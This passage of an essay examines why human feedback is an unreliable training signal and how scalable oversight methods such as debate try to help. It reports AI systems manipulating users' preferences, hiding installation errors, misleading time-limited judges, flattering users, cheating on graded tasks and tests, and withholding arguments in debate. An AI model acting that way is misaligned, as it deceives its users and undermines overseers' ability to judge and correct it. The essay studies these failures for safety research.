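Their simplest example concerns a man called Bob. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he naturally is would give the conspiracy content a score of −100. Once he has seen it he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives it +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 with the original Bob, and that the system counts each step by how Bob feels at the time. If it shows him the content at every one of *H* steps, the total is

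−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

The system breaks even over two steps, gains 100 over three, and gains 800 over ten. Any system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would have asked it not to. Bob's later scores are sincere because he now likes what he sees.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that count someone else's verdict, or Bob's verdict at a different time, and find faults in all of them. If only Bob's final opinion counts, a system can score better by manipulating him, even over a single step, because he approves of the manipulation once it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF as usually applied to language models resembles this rule, since raters compare answers after reading them.

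Counting only Bob's initial opinion protects him if he encounters the system before his conversion. If he encounters it afterwards, it keeps showing him the content and will pull him back in if he ever changes his mind. The rule can also change people. In another example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

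A more cautious rule allows only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing. An assistant that followed this rule would be safe but often useless.

Making the system plan less far ahead also does little to help. It would save Bob, but clickbait attracts people immediately and loses their trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it.

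The mathematics does not determine which Bob is right. If the content were piano lessons, which a child hates at first and then comes to love, the same numbers would describe a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues make this point and conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the correct standard. The model also assumes that the system can change the person, so it shows when a system would have an incentive to do so but not how easily real people change.

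More evidence on that question has appeared since 2024. In the persuasion experiments of June 2026, AI systems outdid professional canvassers, which shows that AI can influence people's decisions at least briefly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also cites research on sycophantic models, which take a user's side more often than human evaluators of the same situations do. Users preferred these models and trusted them more. The paper also cites a study of real conversations with Claude by Sharma and colleagues, which found patterns in which users' beliefs, values or actions came to fit reality less well. Those users rated the conversations favourably.

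This last finding is close to the case of Bob, because the rating goes up as the judgement behind it gets worse. But it doesn't show that a system had learned to change people because changed people give higher scores. Researchers have observed AI systems influencing people. The incentive to seek that influence follows from the model under stated assumptions, and a lasting change in the judges that developers depend on is still a prediction.

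### Will people adapt?

People have lived through rapid change before, and they get better at unfamiliar tasks with practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* considers a version of this objection, that users may learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete, and that today's worrying results may reflect a period of transition.

This is partly true. By one estimate, developers' output at the software company was about one and a half times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, and about twice its earlier level after nine months. That looks like people learning to use a new tool, although the tools were also improving. The researchers who graded the AI papers could do so confidently because they had become familiar with a new question over months of work.

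The position paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. It adds that AI capabilities are advancing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference between the tools matters mainly because of the feedback users get afterwards. Someone who follows a bad link usually knows within seconds and learns something about the search engine, but a person who approves a bad step in a long plan may not find out for months, if ever. Practice without that kind of correction can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

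It is harder to say whether people have enough time. At the software company, people produced more code with practice, but careful human review never returned to its earlier speed, and nobody measured whether the reviewers became better judges. Even people who study AI can have outdated expectations. Before the research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what the agents would do. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved all but one, a bug in the software that ran them. The collaborators were right to expect shortcuts and weak judgement in the agents' research, but they underestimated the agents' engineering.

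Adaptation is also hard to interpret when AI has influenced the people who are adapting. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to be rewarded for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. She now thinks she has adapted very well, but her earlier self might be horrified.

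## Why does this undermine human feedback as a training signal?

Developers can test a judge's accuracy before training, but training then changes the cases the judge sees. The earlier result holds less well the more common the judge's mistakes become, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on that increase.

### How 1 per cent becomes 100

Let *B* be the set of cases that a judge gets wrong, and suppose they make up at most a fraction ε of the cases under μ, the natural distribution. Under ν, the distribution that training induces, some cases are more common than before and others are rarer. The ratio ν(*x*)/μ(*x*) measures this change for each case *x*. If a case used to come up once in a thousand questions and now comes up once in a hundred, its ratio is 10. Call the largest ratio *M*. The judge's error rate under ν is then

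ν(*B*) = Σ ν(*x*) = Σ [ν(*x*)/μ(*x*)] μ(*x*) ≤ *M* Σ μ(*x*) = *M*μ(*B*) ≤ *M*ε,

where each sum covers the cases in *B*. If training makes no case more than three times as common, a judge who used to err 1% of the time now errs at most 3% of the time.

Now suppose the judge gets 1,000 of 100,000 equally common cases wrong, and training ends up producing only those 1,000. The probability of each rises from 1/100,000 to 1/1,000, so *M* is 100 and the bound is 100 × 1% = 100%. The judge does get every case wrong, even though their judgement hasn't changed.

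The bound describes the worst case. If training had instead concentrated on 1,000 cases that the judge gets right, *M* would still be 100 and the judge would make no mistakes. But training favours whatever earns high ratings, including bad work that the judge mistakenly rates highly.

A case that never occurs under μ has no finite ratio, so the bound doesn't limit the error. The copied mind is such a case for the probate judge.

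### Picking the best of many answers

The same thing can happen with the answers to a single question. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes *n* answers and the developers keep the one with the highest rating. Suppose that 1% of the model's answers are wrong, but that the judge rates each of these above every right answer. The developers then keep a right answer only if all *n* are right, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The chance of keeping a wrong one is

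1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 1% for one answer, about 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. The average rating of the kept answer rises all the while. A developer who looked only at the ratings would think the system was improving steadily.

This agrees with the bound. The developers can keep an answer only if the model writes it at least once in *n* attempts, which is at most *n* times as likely as writing it in one attempt. So *M* is at most *n*. For ten answers, the bound is 10% and the exact figure is 9.6%.

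The result depends heavily on how the judge rates the wrong answers. If their ratings have the same distribution as those of the right answers, the chance of keeping a wrong one stays at 1% however many answers the model writes. If the judge rates them below every right answer, the developers keep a wrong one only when all *n* are wrong, which happens one time in ten thousand when *n* = 2. Selection is therefore very good at removing mistakes that people notice, which is probably part of the reason RLHF has been so useful, but mistakes that people prefer to right answers become more common.

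In RLHF, the model changes as it trains, so the answers being scored change too. A mistake that looks good may be too rare to appear in most batches, but once it appears and earns a high score, the model will produce it more often and training can reward it again.

### More raters and a reward model

Averaging ratings reduces random error but not systematic error, and selecting the highest-scoring answer makes this difference more important. Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers and one rater scores each, with random, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, purely by luck. With 25 raters per answer, the excess falls to about half a point. A new panel would also reveal that the selected answer had been lucky, because it would give that answer an ordinary score.

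Now suppose one of the answers has a fault that every rater mistakes for a merit, so its average rating is three points above the rest. With one rater per answer, it ranks first about two times in three, and the rest of the time a better answer wins by luck. With 25 raters per answer, it ranks first almost every time, because averaging more ratings removes most of that luck.

The reward model adds another source of error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the score it gets from the reward model that stands in for that person. Suppose the reward model's verdict differs from the raters' on a fraction δ of ordinary answers. Its verdict can be wrong only if the raters are wrong or if it differs from theirs, so its error rate under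 ν is at most *M*(ε + δ). If the raters err on 1% of ordinary answers, the reward model differs from them on 4%, and *M* is 10, up to half of its verdicts under ν could be wrong.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, an abstract from a 2024 workshop, reports that reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to its factual accuracy. Length can become a problem when the reward model extrapolates. If raters slightly preferred two paragraphs to one, the reward model might give its highest score to twenty pages, a length no rater has seen. Raters would object once they saw such an answer, and developers could retrain the reward model on their objections. But if raters consistently prefer whichever answer agrees with them more, new comparisons will only confirm the reward model's error.

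For this reason, Wen and colleagues consider it more harmful for a model to exploit people's judgement than to exploit only the automatic score. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a trained agent that exploited a badly chosen reward in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles hitting the same targets for points, and anyone watching could see that it was not racing.

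### Judges who see only part of what happened

People often judge an AI system's work from a log or a finished product, without seeing everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. The paper generously assumes that the person forms a belief about what probably happened, estimates its value, and tends to prefer the option with the higher estimate. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF then trains the system to maximise the *apparent* value of its behaviour, meaning the value the person would estimate on average.

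For any way of behaving,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose the behaviour that looks best is not the behaviour that is best. Then it has a higher apparent value than the truly best behaviour and a lower true value, so the gap between appearance and truth must be larger. There are only two ways to make it larger, and Lang and colleagues name the failures after them:

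- In *deceptive inflation*, the system looks better because the person overestimates it more.
- In *overjustification*, the system gives up some true value so that the person underestimates it less.

They prove that at least one of these must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install some software and can hide any error messages. Suppose, using made-up values, that a working installation is worth 10 to the user, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with the error hidden is worth −8, because the user doesn't know that anything needs repair. Half of all attempts fail. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, and so estimates the value at −0.8.

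| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.8 |

Training on this user's preferences produces an agent that hides its errors. Showing the error would earn a higher rating if the user thought an empty log had more than a 62.5% chance of concealing a failure.

The user's estimate of 10% may have been accurate before training, when most agents that left an empty log had skipped the job. After training, every empty log conceals a failure. The user formed the belief on one distribution of agents and now applies it to another. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the user knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this unrealistic.

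Overjustification happens when the user is too suspicious of the agent. Suppose an agent installs a package successfully, which is worth 10 if it does so quietly and 7 if it also prints a long log the user would rather not read. If the user thinks there is only a 40% chance that a silent agent did anything, quiet success appears to be worth only 4, so the agent learns to print the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

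If developers knew what a person believes on seeing each log, they could try to correct for what the person can't see and work backwards from the ratings to the person's actual preferences. Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated users in four versions of these examples. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three of them and ordinary RLHF in none, though they put one of the three down to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the user would mind. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a related adjustment for what each rater is likely to know, and reports that the resulting reward models put more weight on factual accuracy.

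Both corrections need a good account of the judge's beliefs or knowledge. Developers can probably get one for a user who reads installation logs. It is much harder to see how they would get one for questions where nobody has studied how people judge.

### An experiment with real judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at misleading people without anyone intending it. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program to solve a puzzle. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

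The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One learned from the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments of this kind without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

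They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
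|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. With the first reading model, the judges did worse than chance. The judges hadn't become careless, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

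The judges' comments suggest how training changed the models. Before training, the reading model often invented plainly irrelevant evidence, or began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its invented statistics were more believable and its arguments were consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, its program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

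Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of the imperfect signals. These models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Extra training alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the models trained on imperfect signals misled people more.

The experiment shows that training against imperfect judgement can make that judgement worse in practice, on tasks that people would get right with more time. It doesn't show an error rate going from 1% to nearly 100%, because these judges were wrong about a third of the time or more to begin with. The tasks were also familiar, and were hard mainly because the judges had so little time. The programming reward was built to resemble hasty checking, although it agreed with the judges' verdicts nearly as well as they agreed with one another. The models date from 2023, so we can't infer from these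 figures how often current systems mislead people.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. Users found that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

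In early May, OpenAI published a longer account of its mistake. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch checks measured sycophancy, and it released the model.

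A thumbs-up is a fair sign that somebody enjoyed an answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer was good for them. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons, so how much they contributed to the problem is uncertain. However, the company's tests with users did favour a model that it withdrew within days.

Each flattering reply might please the person who received it, but users could recognise the pattern as a failure once they compared replies. A model that gave subtly bad advice about an unfamiliar problem might leave no such pattern for them to find.

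### Systems that pursue high scores

In the best-of-*n* example, selection can only promote mistakes that the model already makes. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, now worries that current training methods go further and produce models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. This is according to Rob Wiblin, who introduced a recording of Christiano's Hinton Lectures, three public talks that began in Toronto on 9 November (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports him as adding that models will carry this aim from training into the real world.

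If he is right, a system could look for weaknesses in a judge that no rater had shown during training. The developers' record of past mistakes would be a poor guide to future ones, because the system would be searching for cases outside that record. Infobae reports that Christiano gave the example of a group of AI agents that tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a good mark in a cybersecurity test.

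He also argues that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This can happen through selection alone. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of every 100 tasks, and reviewers would notice nine of the ten cheats. If training removes those nine, the model cheats much less, but reviewers catch none of the cheating that remains, so the model looks completely honest. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues in Xataka's *Reward hacking* that because developers reward what looks good to them, they end up encouraging models to deceive them.

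An experiment at Anthropic partly supports Christiano but also suggests a limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of them badly made or impossible. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

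So this model's pursuit of scores seems to depend on whether a situation looks like a test. That is less worrying than a general willingness to do anything for reward, but it is still a serious problem for human oversight, because a person who rates an AI system's work is also a grader. However, the experiment used unusually bad training tasks, and most of Christiano's argument concerns future systems. Zvi points out that such a system might also get its reward and then not seek further control.

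Christiano expects judging to become harder in any case. He predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, and that people will then have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

### When the error stays small

Human feedback need not fail if attractive mistakes are rare enough and the selection is mild enough, because the error then stays small. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is wrong but more attractive than every right one. The most attractive of 100 answers is then wrong about 1% of the time, and the model would have to write about 7,000 answers before the chance of selecting a wrong one passed one half.

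In RLHF, developers commonly limit optimisation by penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's rating, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose again that 1% of answers are wrong, and that raters rate them one point higher than the right ones. The trained model then gives a wrong answer about 7% of the time when β is 1/2, 60% when β is 1/5, and 99.6% when β is 1/10.

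The same penalty also limits improvement. If the 1% were brilliant answers that deserved their extra point, the percentages would not change, because the penalty is the same whether an answer is brilliant or only seems brilliant. A developer who chooses β = 1/2 to avoid the mistakes also gives up most of the brilliant answers.

On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner describes another limit, a training scheme in which future rewards do not reinforce present actions. An agent trained this way has no incentive to tamper with its reward signal now to score better later. But Lindner says it can still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step, which is all the reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment had to do. In the talk abstract *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) groups this kind of short-sightedness with pessimism and the imitation of humans as ways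 to stop a system from seizing control of its reward. He says all of them appear to make the system less capable.

Fresh ratings help in a different way, by bringing the reward model back into line with the raters, which addresses the δ in the bound. They can also replace the bound if some of them are much more careful than the usual ratings. Suppose developers take 300 random answers from the trained model, give each to experts with plenty of time, and find no mistakes that the ordinary judges missed. They can then be about 95% confident that such mistakes affect fewer than 1% of the model's current answers, without knowing anything about μ. They would have to repeat the audit as training continued, because the answers would keep changing.

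An audit like this would have exposed the problem in Wen and colleagues' reading task, because readers with no time limit had already established the right answers. Such an audit requires someone more reliable than the ordinary judge. Developers can sometimes make judges more reliable by giving them AI assistance, or avoid the need for a better judge by training only on questions that people find easy. In the case of the copied mind, they would have no tested expert to consult.

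A training signal based on checkable outcomes doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observes that people can see who won a chess game without understanding the players' strategies. Training on the result of the game can therefore take a system far beyond what any human player could evaluate move by move. This is the best case for training systems on problems that people can't judge, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained on correct answers show that it can also work for language models.

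But a check covers only what its designers thought to check. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gave current models difficult tasks and left a file containing the answer within reach. According to 24 Kanal's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, even the most honest model, OpenAI's Astra, cheated in 48.2% of trials, and Grok 4.6 did so in 81.5%. Nobody had told the models not to use the file, so some people might call this resourceful. A test that graded only the final answer would have given full marks for an answer copied from the file.

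Many important tasks have some outcomes that people can check and others that they can't. If an AI system drafted a pension law for people who live to three hundred, evaluators could test whether its sums were right, and perhaps whether the fund would remain solvent under various assumptions. But human judges would still have to decide whether the law was fair to the young, and if training rewarded their approval, the system would learn to write laws that seemed fair to them.

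## Can AI assistance and debate bring hard questions back within reach?

A careful audit needs someone who can judge the work, but for a large or highly technical project, there may be nobody with enough time or knowledge. Scalable oversight methods are meant to work without such a person by replacing a question people can't judge with smaller ones they can.

### Three ways to check one pull request

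Suppose an AI has rewritten the software a hospital uses to calculate drug doses. The pull request is 40,000 lines long, and a reviewer has to decide whether the new code ever gives a wrong dose. She could check any single line, but would need months to read them all.

*Amplification*, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives her a team of AI helpers. She asks one which functions can affect a dose, another whether those functions handle premature babies correctly, and a third whether the new code converts units the same way the old code did. A helper may split its question further and pass the parts on. The reviewer combines the answers into a verdict, and the developers train a new model to reach the same verdicts directly. Copies of the new model then replace the helpers, so next time she can take on a harder question with no more effort. If a helper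 makes a mistake that she doesn't notice, the new model learns it.

An *AI critic* is simpler. It reads the pull request and writes, for example, that one function rounds doses up for babies who weigh less than two kilograms. The reviewer then has to check only that function. This works well if the complaint is right, but a judge can also reject bad work for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments test whether judges reach the right verdict, and few test whether they found the real problem. To make the second kind of test possible, they assembled five datasets of long solutions with experts' notes on the errors, on subjects from medicine to the constructed language Lojban. Some of the coding examples include arguments that correctly call a program wrong but misidentify the fault. A reviewer who believed such an argument about the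 dosing software would block it but still not know about the rounding error. A developer who rewarded critics only for correct verdicts would reward them for arguments like this too.

In debate, a second AI system attacks the pull request and the first defends it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an argument might go, with an example that fits the hospital. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong dose for a particular baby. The defender traces the calculation and gets the right dose. The attacker disputes one step of the trace, saying that a standard library doesn't behave as the defender claims. The defender cites the documentation, and the attacker replies that the hospital's live system runs a different version. The reviewer looks up the version number and decides who is right. Her ruling gives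 the developers a reward for training both systems, even though she has not read the rest of the code.

### How a narrow ruling can settle a large question

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced debate in 2018 and supported it with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to solve different problems. A long calculation shows the main idea most clearly.

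Suppose the defender says that a calculation of about a million steps gives the answer 7. The defender must also state the calculation's result at the halfway point. If 7 is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake. The attacker picks a half with a mistake, the defender states the result halfway through it, and they repeat the process. After 20 halvings, only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and the judge checks that step. A defender who has told the truth at every stage will win whichever halves the attacker picks.

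Ordinary arguments branch as well. With ten possible replies at each of six turns, an argument can go a million ways, and a debate follows only one of them. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go. One game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though it leaves out nearly every other possible game, because strong players anticipate many of those games and avoid the bad ones.

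The formal results on debate are strong. A judge whose work grows only as a fixed power of a question's length can reach the right answer to any question in a class called NEXP, provided the debaters play perfectly and can cross-examine each other. This class includes questions whose proofs take exponentially many steps to check. For a question of length *n* = 100 symbols, a judge who needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps, while checking a proof that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

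However, these results rely on the debaters having unlimited computing power, which real systems lack, and on the judge being right about the final step.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The attacker in the long calculation had to know which half contained the mistake. But in an *obfuscated argument*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, both debaters may know that there is a flaw somewhere, and neither can find it with the computing power they have.

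For example, let *x* be the product of two enormous primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that *x* is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a quick way to find them. (RSA encryption relies on this.) A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows she is wrong, but to win he has to pick a range that contains a factor. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, Bob has to pick again, and so on. If only one of the ten claims is false each time and Bob has to guess, he will find the flaw after six rounds in about one in a million debates. Alice almost always wins, so training rewards her for making the false claim.

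Obfuscation also appeared outside mathematics, in earlier experiments with human debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that it affects amplification too. They had already proposed one remedy, *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the defender writes out the entire argument in a form that people could check. For the hospital's software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. An honest debater could then win without solving an impossible problem, but the debaters would have to do most of the work that they had avoided by examining only one small part.

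*Prover-estimator debate* takes a different approach:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it down into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates disagree with his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
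5. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If one of her ten subclaims is false and he can't tell which, he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't tell which one is false either, so she will probably choose a true one, and his estimate for that will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she makes the same kind of argument in the next round, his error will probably be about 1 point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

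The same freedom lets Bob hurt an honest Alice by giving slightly too low probabilities to many true subclaims. The protocol needs a *stability* assumption to prevent this. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, however the errors coincide.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that most of them did. Her claim is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim fails at most 4% of the time, so ρ is 4. A proof that fails if any of its ten steps is wrong is more fragile. With a 1% chance of error in each step, it could fail 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. Over three rounds, the number of debates that training needs before it gets a useful signal grows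 roughly as ρ³, which is 64 for the studies and 1,000 for the proof. The proof's full tree has only 1,000 endings, so debate would save no work in that case.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest letting software check mathematical proofs and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. If Alice is right but has only unstable arguments, she loses and the protocol rejects a true claim, which is safe but unhelpful. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim herself. Each round can have only a few subclaims, because the computing power that the proof allows Bob grows more than eightfold with each extra one.

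The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because of how the preprint defined stability. Three of the coauthors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The corrected theorem still treats human judgement in the last round as the truth, so it guarantees a good outcome on average only if people are right about the claims they finally see. Protocols that allow for wrong human answers need additional mechanisms.

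### What a safety case would have to show

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues fits debate into a larger argument about a particular system. They imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. To call this safe, the developers would have to defend four claims:

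- Training has nearly reached an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
- A system at this equilibrium gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The fraction stays small during use, because the company goes on training the agent through debate.
- The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The first claim could fail if a debater deliberately avoided a strong move. For instance, it might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then never reward that counterargument. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and say they don't yet know how to rule it out.

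The second claim depends on people. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the developers would compare them with the output of an imaginary process that is far too large to run. It follows every branch of every argument and has a simulated person judge each ending. They would need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process's answers are mostly true.

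The assumption of good human input belongs to the second of these tasks. It requires that people's judgements have limited systematic error and that the model imitating people adds little of its own. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in trial debates about subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They acknowledge that good results there may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has identified, and that it is hard to say how much error is acceptable. The debaters may also ask people questions quite unlike those in the trials. Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

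They propose that the company use the agent's paper only if it passes several debates. Like extra raters, repeated debates help against chance errors but not against a mistake all the judges share.

The last two claims restrict the method to *low-stakes* settings, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of harm. Let *L* be the most that one bad decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before the company retrains the agent, *T* the total number of decisions, and ε the error rate that remains after debate training. Ignoring constant factors, the average loss per decision is at most about

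*Lk*/√*T* + *L*ε.

If *L* = 1, *k* = 10 and ε = 1%, the first term falls from 0.1 after 10,000 decisions to 0.001 after 100 million, while the second stays at 0.01. Retraining can make up for changes in the agent's behaviour but can't remove mistakes that the training itself rewards.

If a single decision could be catastrophic, *L* would be enormous and a small average would not be reassuring. Buhl and colleagues say their third and fourth claims do not hold in such cases. They also limit the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased about these questions. They do not think current techniques could support a strong case even within these limits.

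### What happened when people were the judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. That year, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did better in 2023 and 2024 in experiments where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat asking the judge without a debate.

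*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts behind Bowman and colleagues' result, which had looked promising for amplification because it seemed that even an ordinary conversation with an AI helper could make someone a better judge. On a test of factual knowledge, people who got a question right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People who sent no messages did best. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model's.

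A made-up example shows how well that strategy can do. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. A model gets 75% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the model whenever they don't know, they score 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 85%. The team beats both of its members, though the person has not caught a single mistake on a question they couldn't answer. Overseeing a system that knows much more than its judges requires exactly that ability. (The reanalysis found no such pattern for the questions about long stories, where people had little knowledge of their own to use.)

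Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Others who also saw AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

People in the main experiment had much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate. Those with the suggestions scored 73% and the others 74%, while copying GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%.

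Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant wrote of a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." GPT-4's suggestions were part of the problem, since experts who looked at the questions it had got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions would have pointed a non-expert towards the right answer.

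This study shows that more time and access to sources won't necessarily help people who already expect the AI to be right and don't know what a mistake would look like. However, it didn't test debate or a strong critic, and it used old AI models.

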